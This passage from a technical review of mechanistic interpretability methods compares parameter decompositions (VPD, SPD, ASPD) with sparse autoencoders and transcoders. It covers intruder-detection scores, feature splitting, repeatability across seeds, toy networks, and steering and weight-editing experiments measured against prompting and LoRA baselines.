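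## Compare how understandable, repeatable and correct the parts are

Two explanations can reach the same loss with the same number of active parts and differ a lot in quality. A person may be able to label the parts of one but not the other, or one may come out differently each time it is trained. Researchers have tests for both problems, but the tests treat latents and pieces of the weights differently, and parts that pass can still be incorrect. To check correctness, researchers use toy networks whose mechanisms they believe they know.

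### Intruder detection

Intruder detection tests whether the texts on which a part is active have something in common. It takes four steps:

1. Pick a part and collect several texts on which it is active. *Weights Read and Write Features* uses four.
2. Add one text, the intruder, on which the part is not active.
3. Ask a language model, the judge, to find the intruder.
4. Repeat this for many parts and report how often the judge is right.

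With five texts, guessing succeeds 20% of the time. A score of 60% therefore means that the judge recognised the intruder for about half of the parts and guessed for the rest (50% + 10%).

Bushnaq and colleagues ran this test on VPD's subcomponents and on transcoder latents from the same four-layer model. Ignoring importances below 0.1 raised VPD's scores sharply. With that threshold, its subcomponents scored about as well as PLTs and CLTs trained layerwise, and better than those trained end to end.

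They defend the threshold by pointing out that it hardly changes the loss. That seems reasonable, especially since a BatchTopK transcoder also discards its weakest encoder outputs. But a team should then use the same threshold in every test. If it measures loss with all importances above zero and understandability with only those above 0.1, it combines the best results of two slightly different explanations.

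### Texts selected by activation or by importance

To run the test on both kinds of explanation, Bushnaq and colleagues had to define "active" for each. They selected texts for a latent by its activation and texts for a subcomponent by its causal importance.

The score can depend on whether texts are selected by the subcomponent's importance or by how strongly it responds. Suppose a subcomponent reads a direction that is strong in French texts and in recipes, but later layers cancel its effect in recipes. Selecting by importance gives only French texts, so the judge finds the intruder easily. Selecting by response strength gives a mixture, so the judge may fail. Only selecting by importance shows where the network's output depends on the subcomponent. Transcoder latents were tested only on texts selected by response strength.

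The importance values also come from a separate transformer, which might sort texts into coherent groups even when the subcomponent's own inputs have no clear pattern. A high score could then reflect how well the transformer sorts texts more than the quality of the subcomponent.

A fairer test would apply both rules to both methods. A team could select a subcomponent's texts by its subcomponent activation, the local measure described earlier, and a latent's texts by how much removing the latent changes the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues say their subcomponents tend to be active on coherent texts whether activity is measured by subcomponent activation or by importance, but they used only importance for the intruder scores.

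*Weights Read and Write Features* reports much less favorable results for VPD's parts, with an intruder score of 37% for one GPT-2 small matrix and scores near chance on two larger models. It also tests whether the texts that activate a part match what the part writes. The researchers trained a separate SAE on the matrix's output and estimated which latent each of 200 parts affected most. A judge then compared the texts for the part with the texts for the latent, giving 3 points for similar meanings, 2 if uncertain and 1 for different meanings.

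After subtracting the score for random pairs, VPD scored 0.31 out of a possible 2 on GPT-2 small, compared with 0.94 for the PD Transcoder and 1.02 for ASPD. The researchers who ran the test also developed ASPD, and using SAE latents as the standard may favour methods that tie their pieces to latents. Still, the test measures something intruder detection misses, because a label based only on when a piece is active may not describe what the piece does.

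### Parts that the judge gets wrong

Intruder detection works best for parts that activate on a narrow topic. The query and key subcomponents that produce attention to recent tokens are important almost everywhere, so the texts that activate them can be about anything. The judge would probably do no better than chance at picking the intruder, although Bushnaq and colleagues identified what these subcomponents do by removing them.

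Parts that respond to a token's position in the sequence are also hard to recognise from the text's meaning. Two query subcomponents in the same layer tend to be active just after the first token of a sequence, and Bushnaq and colleagues say their automatic labels did not capture this.

Narrower parts can get higher intruder scores without giving a better explanation. If a transcoder replaces its latent for sport with separate latents for tennis, football and rowing, the judge's task becomes easier because four texts about tennis have more in common than four texts about sport. But the explanation now has more parts and no longer shows whether the network treats all sports alike. A team should therefore report intruder scores together with a test for feature splitting.

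### Feature splitting

Feature splitting happens when a method with a larger dictionary replaces a broad part with several narrow ones. The number of parts then depends on the size of the dictionary, so it is weak evidence about the network.

VPD's training is meant to prevent this kind of splitting, for the same reason that it rules out a lookup table of the training data. Suppose a layer passes two numbers on unchanged, and a decomposition describes it with three narrow pieces whose directions are 60 degrees apart. Each piece reads and writes along its own direction. On the input (1, 0), the decomposition marks only the first piece as needed, and that piece alone gives the correct output. If the neighbouring piece also stays on, the output becomes (1.25, 0.43), which is too long and points the wrong way. VPD's masks often leave unneeded pieces on, so the loss penalises such splitting.

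Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the number of subcomponents in their main run. In every case, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were active at least once per million tokens, and sparsity and reconstruction stayed about the same. When PLTs and CLTs were enlarged from about 4,000 to 32,000 latents, the number in use grew almost in proportion. The researchers say they saw the same stability in every other model they decomposed with VPD or SPD, including toy models and a small language model trained on simple stories.

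VPD never ran short of subcomponents in this experiment, because even half the main run's capacity is 19,456, nearly three times as many as were in use. The result therefore shows that VPD, unlike the transcoders, leaves spare capacity unused. It doesn't show that VPD would find the same parts with any smaller dictionary.

The count also depends on how "in use" is defined. The main run's 9,972 "alive" subcomponents had an average importance above one in a million. Importance can't exceed 1, so each of them must have an importance above zero on more than one token per million. At least 9,972 subcomponents should therefore be active at least once per million tokens, but the reported count is 7,000 or fewer. The lower count probably comes from a stricter threshold for "active", or from a sample too small to catch the rarest subcomponents. A team should check that the count also stays flat under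 the looser definition, because rare or weak subcomponents could be splitting.

### Do the extra latents point in similar directions?

When a dictionary grows, the additional latents might represent features that the smaller dictionary missed, rather than split features it already had. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore compared the directions that parts write in a small and a large version of each explanation. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.5, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

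In the PLT with about 4,000 latents, 57.0% of the latents had more than one match in the PLT with about 32,000. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest. Capacity increased eightfold in both comparisons, and the results were qualitatively similar with thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7.

The 57.0% is fairly good evidence that PLTs split features. The 2.7% is harder to interpret, because a subcomponent without several matches may have one match or none. Bushnaq and colleagues note that VPD's directions had low similarity across the runs. Between two runs with different random seeds, the best match for a write direction has an average cosine of only 0.48, just below the threshold. Many subcomponents may therefore have no match, which would indicate poor repeatability. Reporting the shares with no match, one match and several matches would separate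 feature splitting from poor repeatability.

Even if VPD ignores spare capacity, its penalties still influence how finely it splits the weights. In one of the SPD paper's toy networks, Bushnaq and colleagues found that too strong an importance penalty split an output matrix, which they believed was a single mechanism of rank 50, into roughly one piece for each of 100 input features. In the VPD paper, they say this largely disappeared once they stopped masks from becoming negative. VPD also has a frequency penalty to encourage some splitting. Varying that penalty's strength would test VPD's count of parts more severely than adding capacity does.

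### How similar are two training runs?

To measure repeatability, researchers train a method twice with different random seeds. For each part from one run, they find the most similar part from the other and then average these best cosines. Bushnaq and colleagues report the following averages, along with some for VPD before any training:

| Parts compared | Average best cosine | Before training |
|---|---|---|
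| PLT latents, layerwise training | 0.81 | Not given |
| CLT latents, layerwise training | 0.61 | Not given |
| PLT latents, end-to-end training | 0.44 | Not given |
| CLT latents, end-to-end training | 0.35 | Not given |
| VPD write directions | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| VPD read directions | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| VPD rank-one pieces | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| VPD components (grouped pieces) | 0.32 | Not given |

The untrained values are above zero because each part is matched to the most similar candidate. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value, but the highest cosine among several hundred or several thousand candidates will be well above that.

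It would be a mistake to read the 0.28 for VPD's rank-one pieces against the 0.81 for PLT latents. The cosine of two matrices multiplies their entries pair by pair, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of both matrices. For rank-one matrices, the sum separates into two factors:

cos(u₁v₁ᵀ, u₂v₂ᵀ) = cos(u₁, u₂) × cos(v₁, v₂)

Two pieces whose write directions have a cosine of 0.8, and whose read directions do too, therefore have a matrix cosine of only 0.64. Multiplying VPD's averages for write and read directions gives 0.48 × 0.52, or 0.25, close to the reported 0.28. (An exact match isn't expected, because the best match for a piece's write direction may belong to a different piece from the best match for its read direction.)

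To compare the two methods on the same scale, a team could treat each PLT latent as a rank-one piece too. If the read directions of PLT latents repeated at 0.81, their matrix cosine would be about 0.65. Layerwise PLTs would still be more repeatable than VPD, but the comparison would be 0.65 against 0.28.

The similarity expected by chance also differs between kinds of object. Bushnaq and colleagues calculate that, in a model of this size, two random attention heads score about 0.14 on a matrix cosine that compares the directions they read, while two of VPD's untrained rank-one pieces score about 0.01 even when each is matched with the closest one available. A cosine of 0.14 would therefore be no evidence that two heads are similar, but it would show a clear resemblance between two rank-one pieces.

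### Why end-to-end training repeats less well

The training objective matters at least as much as the choice between activations and weights. PLTs fall from 0.81 to 0.44 when trained on the model's final output. VPD is also trained on the final output, and its read and write directions do slightly better than 0.44. One likely reason is that many different internal changes leave the final output almost the same, while layerwise training also has to match every intermediate activation.

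Using two seeds to train the version of VPD that has an extra loss on intermediate activations would show how much of the gap comes from the objective.

Low repeatability can also be harmless. Suppose again that a layer passes two numbers on unchanged. One run splits the layer into a piece for each axis, and another splits it into pieces along two diagonals at 45 degrees to the axes. The best matches between the runs have a cosine of only 0.71 as directions and 0.50 as matrices. But in each run the two pieces add up to the same map, and every input that uses both numbers needs both pieces, so the runs differ only in their choice of coordinates.

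If most of VPD's disagreement between runs were of this kind, grouping pieces into components should remove much of it, but grouping only raises the matrix cosine from 0.28 to 0.32. This suggests that the runs differ more substantially, although the researchers did not tune their grouping method carefully, so it may have failed to join the right pieces.

High repeatability doesn't make an explanation correct, either. Splitting a network into its neurons gives the same parts every time. Braun and colleagues describe this kind of explanation as accurate but needlessly long, with parts that mix unrelated functions.

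### Toy networks with known mechanisms

Nobody knows the correct parts of a real language model, so researchers also test their methods on toy networks simple enough to have a plausible right answer.

The clearest case is the superposition model that stores five features in two dimensions. Its weight matrix has one column per feature, and an input with only one feature uses only that feature's column. Braun and colleagues treat five rank-one matrices as the correct answer, each containing one column and zeros elsewhere. Many standard methods for splitting a matrix cannot produce this answer. Singular value decomposition, for instance, gives at most two pieces because the matrix has rank two.

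The table gives two scores for each method. The direction score is the average cosine between a true column and the closest recovered one, and the length score is the average ratio of their lengths. A perfect result is 1 for both.

| Toy network | Method | Direction | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
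| 40 features in 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with an extra layer that copies its input | SPD | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with an extra layer that copies its input | SPD | 1.000 | 1.031 |

Bushnaq and colleagues report in the SPD paper that APD failed on the networks with the extra layer. Even for the smallest network, Braun and colleagues had to change how APD estimated which components mattered, and they call training in that setting very brittle.

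The network that computes x + ReLU(x) for 100 features with 50 neurons is a harder test. Braun and colleagues tested APD's components on it by removing half of them at a time. The output usually changed little when they kept the components for the features in the input, but it changed a lot when they removed those components. Some components also computed part of the output for another feature, so removing them caused large errors whenever that other feature was present.

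SPD gave cleaner results on this network, but it needed a suitable importance penalty. If the penalty was too weak, several pieces were important for the same feature, and if it was too strong, importances dropped far below 1 and the output became inaccurate. When Bushnaq and colleagues spread the neurons over two layers, SPD still found a piece for every feature. However, the pieces contributed slightly too much to the output, and the researchers could not explain why.

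These results are encouraging, but knowing the answer makes the test easier. A researcher can tell that the penalty is right when the expected pattern appears, but can't check it this way in a real language model.

Braun and colleagues also justify the five matrices as the right answer by showing that they sum to the network's weights, that each input needs few of them and that each has rank one. APD's losses reward these same properties, so the choice of right answer isn't independent of the methods. The tests therefore show that APD and SPD can find the decomposition they aim for, even when it has more pieces than the matrix's rank. They provide less evidence that this decomposition is the right one to aim for. The two methods also disagree about the output matrix of the 50-neuron network, which shows that the "known" answer can be in doubt.

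### Activation-level methods on the same networks

In these experiments, Braun et al. and Bushnaq et al. score only parameter-level methods, so the results can't show that these methods recover known mechanisms better than SAEs or transcoders do. The SPD paper argues that a transcoder would keep splitting the copying layer, but doesn't train one to test this.

An SAE would be easy to add to the comparison on the basic superposition model. The columns of the model's weight matrix are also the five directions in which it stores its features, so a team could train an SAE on the two-dimensional activations and calculate the same direction score. The copying layer would be a less neutral test. A parameter-level method should find two pieces there, as SPD did. A transcoder with five latents, one for each feature, would be wrong by that standard, but it could still correctly describe what passes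 through the layer.

The 50-neuron network would be the most informative test. A transcoder with 100 latents could calculate ReLU(x) separately for each feature, which the network cannot do with 50 neurons. If the latents matched the 100 features, the transcoder might look completely successful even though it hid how the network shares neurons between features. A team should therefore score whether a method finds the right features separately from whether it finds the right weights behind them.

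### Can there be more than one correct explanation?

All these tests are easier to interpret if each network has a single correct decomposition, and Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that it does. Many different settings of a network's weights work about equally well, which may be part of why networks learn so easily. They think the same could be true of explanations, so that many decompositions might be equally good and faithful to the network. They have the same doubt about SAEs and transcoders. They are unsure how much weight to give similarity between seeds, and they prefer a faithful explanation to one that is merely repeatable.

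This position is sensible, but it makes VPD harder to prove wrong, because if two runs disagree, one can always say that both are correct. VPD also fails under long adversarial searches, so nobody has yet shown two different decompositions of this language model that both fully meet VPD's standard.

ASPD, the method in *Weights Read and Write Features*, narrows the choice of weight pieces by tying each one to an activation feature. But the features may vary. Even layerwise PLTs, the most repeatable method in the seed comparison, reach 0.81 out of 1. Braun and colleagues also note that learned dictionaries of activations don't seem to settle on one standard set of units.

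Researchers can avoid part of the problem by testing whether their conclusions repeat, as well as whether individual parts do. In VPD's main run, one query piece and one key piece appear to produce most of the attention to recent tokens. A second run might split this mechanism among four pieces with quite different directions. If removing those four had the same effect on each head's attention as removing the original two, the conclusion would hold even though the parts had changed. If no small group of pieces had that effect, the original finding might depend on the particular run.

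## Compare the methods by changing the network

The fairest way to compare explanations made of different kinds of parts is to use them to change the network's behaviour and measure the result. Scores for sparsity, loss and understandability all depend on what one counts as an active part, and measuring behaviour avoids most of this difficulty. For example, if a team wants a model to complete emoticons with "o", it can measure the probability of "o" after an emoticon's first character. This measure works the same way whether the team changed a latent, edited the weights or added an instruction to the prompt.

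This comparison measures usefulness more than correctness, though. A team can train a model to write "o" without understanding how it works. A successful edit is evidence for an explanation only if it does better than methods that need no explanation, or if the explanation let someone predict the edit's side effects.

### Changing a latent and changing a weight

The usual way to intervene with an SAE is to clamp a latent, which means setting its activation to a chosen value α while the model runs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use a version that adds the SAE's reconstruction error back in, so that only the latent's contribution changes:

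x′ = x + (α − z)d

Here x is the original activation, z is the latent's own value and d is the direction it writes. In the earlier SAE example, the activation was (3, 1), and the only active latent had value 2 and wrote along (1.4, 0.3). Clamping that latent to 5 adds 3 × (1.4, 0.3) to the activation, giving (7.2, 1.9).

With a parameter-level method, researchers change a piece of a weight matrix once and then run the edited model as usual. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (1, 3) contains a piece that reads (0, 1) and writes (0, 3). If they change the piece to write (−4, 0), the rows become (2, −4) and (1, 0). The input (1, 0) still gives (2, 1), because it has no component along (0, 1), but (3, −1) now gives (10, 3) instead of (6, 0).

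These interventions also differ in when they act. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp the latent at every token, even where it would have been inactive, while an edited piece has no effect on inputs with no component along its read direction. Multiplying the latent's activation by a constant instead would remove this difference, because it changes nothing where the latent is inactive.

A comparison could then follow this protocol:

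1. Choose one target behaviour and a set of test texts before looking at any explanation. Select the texts by their content, not by whether some latent or subcomponent is active on them.
2. Let each method use its natural intervention, such as rescaling a latent at run time or rewriting a piece of the weights permanently.
3. Give every method the same labelled examples, and allow the same number of attempts at choosing parts and settings.
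4. Vary the strength of each intervention and plot success against off-target effects. Compare the methods at equal success, because an intervention that does nothing has no side effects.
5. Measure off-target effects close to the intended change, on the same tokens in other contexts, and on unrelated text.
6. Include a prompt, a small trained weight update and a change to randomly chosen parts as baselines.
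7. Before running the test, write down which texts each intervention should affect, going by the labels of the parts it changes.

Nobody seems to have run a comparison like this with both kinds of method. The existing experiments each cover some of it.

### Steering with latents against prompting and LoRA

Activation-level methods have had the harder tests against simple baselines. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *AxBench*, a benchmark that gives a model an ordinary instruction, such as "Write a poem", and tries to make it work a certain concept, such as baseball, into the answer. A second language model scores the answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

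3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. Clamping a latent so high that the model writes only "baseball" therefore results in an overall score of zero.

Wu and colleagues concluded that even simple baselines steer better than SAEs. Prompting did best, ahead of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a low-rank matrix to add to them.

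Jørgensen and Hansen argue that this result underestimates SAEs. Wu and colleagues had used existing labels from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues latents, and had chosen one clamping strength for all latents. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched latents to the tags users gave their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A latent matched "baseball" if it was active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag and on few tokens in other posts. They discarded latents that seemed to have little influence on the model's output and kept the 50 best matches for each site. They then tried 20 clamping strengths for each match and had the model generate 20 answers at each strength.

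On Gemma-2-9b-it, a Google model with nine billion parameters, these latents came close to the original benchmark's LoRA score at several of the sites. They still did worse than prompting, which the researchers say is hard to match because the model was trained to follow prompts. They describe steering with latents as a controlled way of damaging a model and see its value mainly in research, where it can confirm that a latent's label is right.

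The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the original benchmark, with its original concepts. When they reran prompting with their new concepts, its scores went up too, possibly because the new labels were simpler. LoRA might well have improved with the new concepts too. The 50 matches are also concepts for which a good latent exists, and a team that starts with a behaviour it wants to change may find no such latent.

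Their experiment does support two more modest conclusions. First, the choice of latent matters a great deal, because the latents they selected steered better than random ones even when both kept their Neuronpedia labels. Second, sparsity mattered little. SAEs with about 10 active latents per token steered about as well as much denser ones, so a low L0 is not a good guide to how useful an explanation is for steering.

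*AxBench* has no parameter-level entry, and it measures off-target effects only in the answer where the concept should appear. It doesn't test whether the intervention makes the model worse on other texts, where a permanent weight edit could do the most damage.

### The emoticon edit

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a smaller problem. They tried to edit their 67-million-parameter model so that it would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, with "o" after ":". Most colons do not begin an emoticon, so the edit couldn't change the model's prediction after every colon. It had to use information about the context that the model already computes.

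They picked one of the layer 2 subcomponents that are active on emoticons and changed its write direction to

−α × (output direction of "o")

The output direction of "o" is the residual-stream direction that raises that token's probability. The minus sign is there because the subcomponent reads a negative amount on emoticons, like the piece that read −1 from (3, −1) above, and the two negatives cancel. The researchers did no training and varied only the strength α.

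For comparison, the researchers trained LoRAs on the same weight matrix. Each training example contained a token on which the emoticon subcomponent was important and the 20 tokens on either side. One loss rewarded predicting "o" after that token, and another penalised any change in the predictions for the surrounding tokens. They then plotted the probability of "o" against the KL divergence from the original model, first on the surrounding tokens and then on text from the whole dataset.

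| LoRA training examples | Better on surrounding tokens | Better on the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | LoRA | VPD edit |
| 947 | LoRA | LoRA |

The mathematics gives reason to expect this pattern. The VPD edit replaces one rank-one piece with another that has the same read direction, so it changes the matrix by a rank-one amount. A LoRA on that matrix could learn this change, or a better one if it exists. VPD can therefore only have an advantage when the training examples leave the LoRA too much freedom. Ten examples contain about 400 surrounding tokens, compared with nearly 38,000 for 947 examples, so they give little information about how the model should behave on the rest of its data.

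Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents, but they used the first editing technique they tried. One more layer follows the edited one, and they suggest that choosing a write direction that disturbs that layer less might reduce the side effects. They also suggest training a LoRA restricted to the directions of certain subcomponents.

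VPD also helped define the test. The researchers measured success only on tokens where the emoticon subcomponent was active, so emoticons that it missed did not count against the edit. The LoRA's 947 examples came from the same subcomponent, so the LoRA is partly a product of VPD. Without the decomposition, someone would have had to find those emoticons another way. The experiment included no transcoder, although a transcoder latent that is active on emoticons would be an obvious comparison.

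### Removing German with one number

A follow-up from Goodfire, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, comes closer to the protocol. The goal was to destroy the same model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. The intervention used a trainable number to scale one German-related subcomponent in the value matrix of the last attention layer. The baselines were LoRAs of rank 1 and rank 4 on all 24 matrices, with about 55,000 and 221,000 trainable numbers respectively. Goodfire tuned the learning rate separately for each method and each amount of German training text, and ran each setting with nine random seeds.

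The aim was to raise the loss on German to 10.83, the level of uniform guessing, while raising the loss on English by less than 0.1. Training the single number achieved this with about 4 German tokens, while both kinds of LoRA needed 32. A third kind, a rank-1 LoRA restricted to the subcomponent's own matrix, needed a number in between.

The four-token figure is misleading, as the post acknowledges. VPD's training had already included a lot of German, and somebody had to label the subcomponents before anyone could choose this one. For a single edit, collecting another 28 tokens of German would take far less work than training VPD and labeling its subcomponents.

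The side effects on other languages are more interesting. The experiment mistakenly penalised damage only to English. With 2,048 German training tokens, the LoRAs often badly damaged French, Spanish and Italian. So did a first version of the subcomponent edit, which rescaled 16 subcomponents. The author then found that most of their labels referred to foreign text in general and only one to German alone. Rescaling only that subcomponent left French and Spanish almost unharmed.

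The labels made it possible to identify what had gone wrong and find a repair that worked, as one would hope from an explanation. They were not entirely reliable, because the edit still damaged Italian, and a closer look suggested that the subcomponent was not purely German.

But only one of the methods got a second attempt. The post doesn't report adding French, Spanish and Italian to the texts that the LoRA had to preserve, which would probably have reduced its damage too. The experiment supports the claim that a labelled subcomponent can limit the damage when someone forgets to list everything worth preserving. The best solution also gave the subcomponent a negative multiplier. VPD trains only with multipliers between 0 and 1, so its training gives no assurance about the effects of negative multipliers.

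A reader asked whether an SAE would have worked as well. The author replied that it is unclear what the closest SAE edit would be, since an SAE's directions are not part of the weights, and that a constant steering vector would also affect texts without German. However, there is a run-time intervention without that problem. A team could find a latent for German and multiply its activation z by a trainable number m:

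x′ = x + (m − 1)zd

This change also has one trainable number, and it leaves the activation unchanged wherever the latent is inactive. Setting m = 0 removes the latent's contribution, and a negative m reverses it. The same change works for a transcoder latent, with the MLP's output in place of x. Testing it would take little compute and would show whether the good result on French and Spanish comes from decomposing weights or just from having a part labelled "German".

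### How ASPD ties weights to activations

*Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026) directly compares weight edits based on several decompositions. It introduces ASPD, which learns an SAE and a weight decomposition together, using a single sparse code for both. Each latent in the code represents a feature of the residual stream and switches one rank-one piece of a weight matrix on or off.

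At each token, ASPD works as follows:

1. An encoder reads the residual stream r and selects the active latents. On average, 32 are active per token.
2. A decoder rebuilds r from those latents, as in an ordinary SAE.
3. Each active latent switches on its own piece of the matrix W. The piece reads the matrix's input x along v and writes along u.
4. The sum of these contributions has to match the matrix's actual output:

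Wx ≈ g₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + g₂(v₂ · x)u₂ + …

Each g is 1 if the latent is active and 0 if not. Training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus the squared error in rebuilding r, each divided by the variance of what it tries to match. (A small extra loss revives latents that have stopped being active.)

Unlike VPD, ASPD is trained with a loss at the output of the matrix it decomposes, so the training signal does not have to pass through all the later layers. The paper argues that this is why ASPD works in larger models. It also tests the PD Transcoder (the single-matrix transcoder described earlier) and a version of VPD with this local loss added. Unlike the transcoder's switches, ASPD's can depend on the residual stream even though the pieces read the matrix's input.

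### ASPD's results

The experiments cover an MLP input matrix in GPT-2 small, an MLP output matrix in Google's Gemma-2-2B and an attention output matrix in Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B. Each method had 24,576 pieces for GPT-2 and 36,864 for the larger models, and was trained on 2 billion tokens.

The table gives results in the order GPT-2, Gemma, Qwen. Chance level is 20% for the intruder score and 0 for the meaning match. The meaning match is the earlier test of whether the texts that activate a piece fit what it writes. Overlap is the average share of token types that two pieces have in common, so a high value means many pieces are redundant.

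| Method | Intruder score | Overlap | Meaning match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 68%, 62%, 57% | 0.01, 0.03, 0.03 | 1.02, 0.30, 0.61 |
| PD Transcoder | 54%, 29%, 60% | 0.00, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.94, 0.27, 0.64 |
| VPD | 37%, 20%, 22% | 0.01, 0.44, 0.18 | 0.31, −0.02, 0.17 |
| VPD with local loss | 43%, 25%, 24% | 0.00, 0.14, 0.24 | 0.45, 0.07, 0.10 |

ASPD does much better than VPD on the two larger models. It doesn't consistently beat the PD Transcoder, which does about as well on Qwen but much worse on Gemma's intruder test. So much of the gap between ASPD and VPD may come from what ASPD and the transcoder share, such as their local loss and their way of choosing a fixed number of active pieces.

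For the editing test, the researchers trained a separate SAE on each matrix's output. They picked one of its latents as the target, estimated which pieces of the matrix affected that latent most, and subtracted up to 50 of those pieces from the weights. They then ran a million tokens through the edited model and calculated what share of the total change in the SAE's latents occurred in the target. They also divided this share by the share they got by subtracting the same number of randomly chosen pieces.

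| Method | Share of the change on the target | Ratio to random pieces |
|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 4.0%, 1.3%, 5.3% | 3.1, 2.7, 6.7 |
| PD Transcoder | 4.9%, 1.2%, 5.0% | 3.0, 4.3, 2.5 |
| VPD | 1.7%, 0.4%, 2.0% | 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 |
| VPD with local loss | 0.7%, 0.6%, 2.1% | 0.3, 0.7, 1.1 |

When the researchers targeted several latents at once, the ratios on Qwen were 11.1 for ASPD and 0.8 for VPD.

The ratios make the differences between methods look larger than the shares do. On Qwen, ASPD has a ratio of 6.7 and VPD 0.9, but their shares are 5.3% and 2.0%. The PD Transcoder has nearly the same share as ASPD but a ratio of only 2.5. Dividing each share by its ratio shows that removing random pieces puts about 0.8% of the change on the target for ASPD, and about 2% for both the PD Transcoder and VPD. ASPD's ratio is therefore high partly because its random edits put so little of the change on the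 target.

Even the best share is low in absolute terms, so "localised" here means better than random but not precise. When ASPD edits one latent in Qwen, about 95% of the measured change falls on other latents. This is partly because the test often removes many pieces to change a single latent, and because related latents may reasonably change together.

### Damage that the editing score cannot detect

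The researchers measured changes only on tokens where the target latent was active, but a permanent weight edit also affects every other token. This matters especially for ASPD, because its switches are not part of the weights.

Suppose a layer passes two numbers on unchanged and only receives (3, 0) or (0, 3). ASPD could describe its behaviour on the first input with a piece that reads (1, −2), writes (1, 0) and is switched off for the second input. The piece turns (3, 0) into (3, 0), which reconstructs the layer's output perfectly. Subtracting the piece from the layer's matrix leaves the rows (0, 2) and (0, 1). The edited layer then turns (3, 0) into (0, 0), as intended, but it also turns (0, 3) into (6, 3). The edit would still get a perfect score if it were tested only on the first input.

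The pieces that ASPD learns in practice may largely avoid this problem. But we can't tell from the score whether they do, and ASPD omits the two losses that would discourage it. One makes the pieces sum to the weights, and the other removes unneeded pieces at random.

Both losses made the PD Transcoder worse on many measures. The sum requirement lowered the intruder scores from 54%, 29% and 60% to 45%, 24% and 36%. In the editing tests, it roughly halved the ratio on GPT-2 and Gemma but barely affected the share of change on the target, which was 4.9%, 1.2% and 5.0% without the requirement and 4.6%, 1.3% and 4.7% with it. The removal loss did more harm, lowering the intruder scores to between 18% and 24%. For VPD with the local loss, however, leaving out the removal loss cut the share on Qwen from 2.1% to 0.1%. *Weights Read and Write Features* says that this loss probably provides important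 properties and leaves adding it to ASPD for later.

The editing test also stops at the output of the edited matrix. It doesn't measure what the model goes on to predict, so it is not a behavioural outcome in the sense used here, and it includes no LoRA or prompt. (In a separate study of GPT-2, the researchers did show that removing certain pieces changes where attention heads attend.)

### Did VPD get a fair trial?

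Like the meaning match, the editing test uses SAE latents as its standard, which may favour ASPD and the PD Transcoder. A VPD piece that has a real function but affects several latents at once would score badly.

ASPD may have had an additional advantage on Qwen. For attention output matrices, its encoder reads the residual stream after the attention layer has written to it, so the stream already contains the output that the pieces have to reproduce. But the PD Transcoder reads only the matrix's input and does about as well as ASPD on most measures for this model, so the extra information probably doesn't explain much of the gap between ASPD and VPD.

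A rival team ran VPD on one matrix at a time with 2 billion tokens, whereas its developers decomposed a whole small model with about 13 billion. In a model with dozens of layers, weakening parts of one matrix may barely change the final output, which gives VPD little to learn from. The team also used the same VPD loss coefficients for all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues advise adjusting several settings for each new model.

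The researchers did make some effort to help VPD. They noticed that its sparsity penalty often came out too weak or too strong, and tried a version that adjusts the penalty automatically. It did no better, with intruder scores of 34% on GPT-2 and 20% on Qwen. They also repeated the intruder test with the threshold of 0.1 that Bushnaq and colleagues recommend:

| Method | Intruder score, threshold of 0 | Intruder score, threshold of 0.1 |
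|---|---|---|
| VPD | 37%, 20%, 22% | 53%, 22%, 26% |
| VPD with local loss | 43%, 25%, 24% | 41%, 38%, 34% |

With the threshold, VPD matches the PD Transcoder's 54% on GPT-2. The version with the local loss beats the PD Transcoder's 29% on Gemma. The paper concludes that neither version of VPD produces interpretable pieces on the larger models, but this fits plain VPD better than it fits the version with the local loss.

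These results still count somewhat against VPD. In a May 2026 post, republished in audio by LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), its developers described parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". A competent outside team then applied it to such models, following the published method fairly closely, and got pieces that were hardly better than chance. At the least, VPD seems difficult to use on a new model without its developers' experience.

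As of early October 2026, those developers seem not to have published a reply, and nobody seems to have independently repeated the comparison. The German experiment used the original small model and does not address the problem. The simplest next step would be to run ASPD on that model, which already has a well-tuned VPD decomposition, and use both methods to make the emoticon and German edits. The comparison would also include a transcoder latent rescaled at run time and a LoRA given the same examples. Each method would be scored on how much it changes the model's predictions, both on the intended texts and on everything else.

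## Choose a method for the task

For most tasks, nobody has tested both kinds of method on the same model. A team choosing between them has to rely on separate case studies, on what each kind can read or change, and on the size of the largest model each has been applied to.

### How large a model each kind can explain

Activation-level methods have been applied to much larger models than parameter-level methods have. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used transcoders for every MLP in five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. They call their work the largest study of its kind on open models. Developers have gone further with their own models, studying Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size is undisclosed, and one layer of GPT-4.

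The largest language model that VPD's developers have decomposed has 67 million parameters. *Weights Read and Write Features* applies ASPD to all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million. That decomposition has 442,368 pieces, and 2,304 of them (32 per matrix) are active at a typical token. The ASPD results for Qwen-3-8B cover only one matrix, so they don't show that anyone can trace a computation through the weights of a model that large.

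### Detecting a concept at run time

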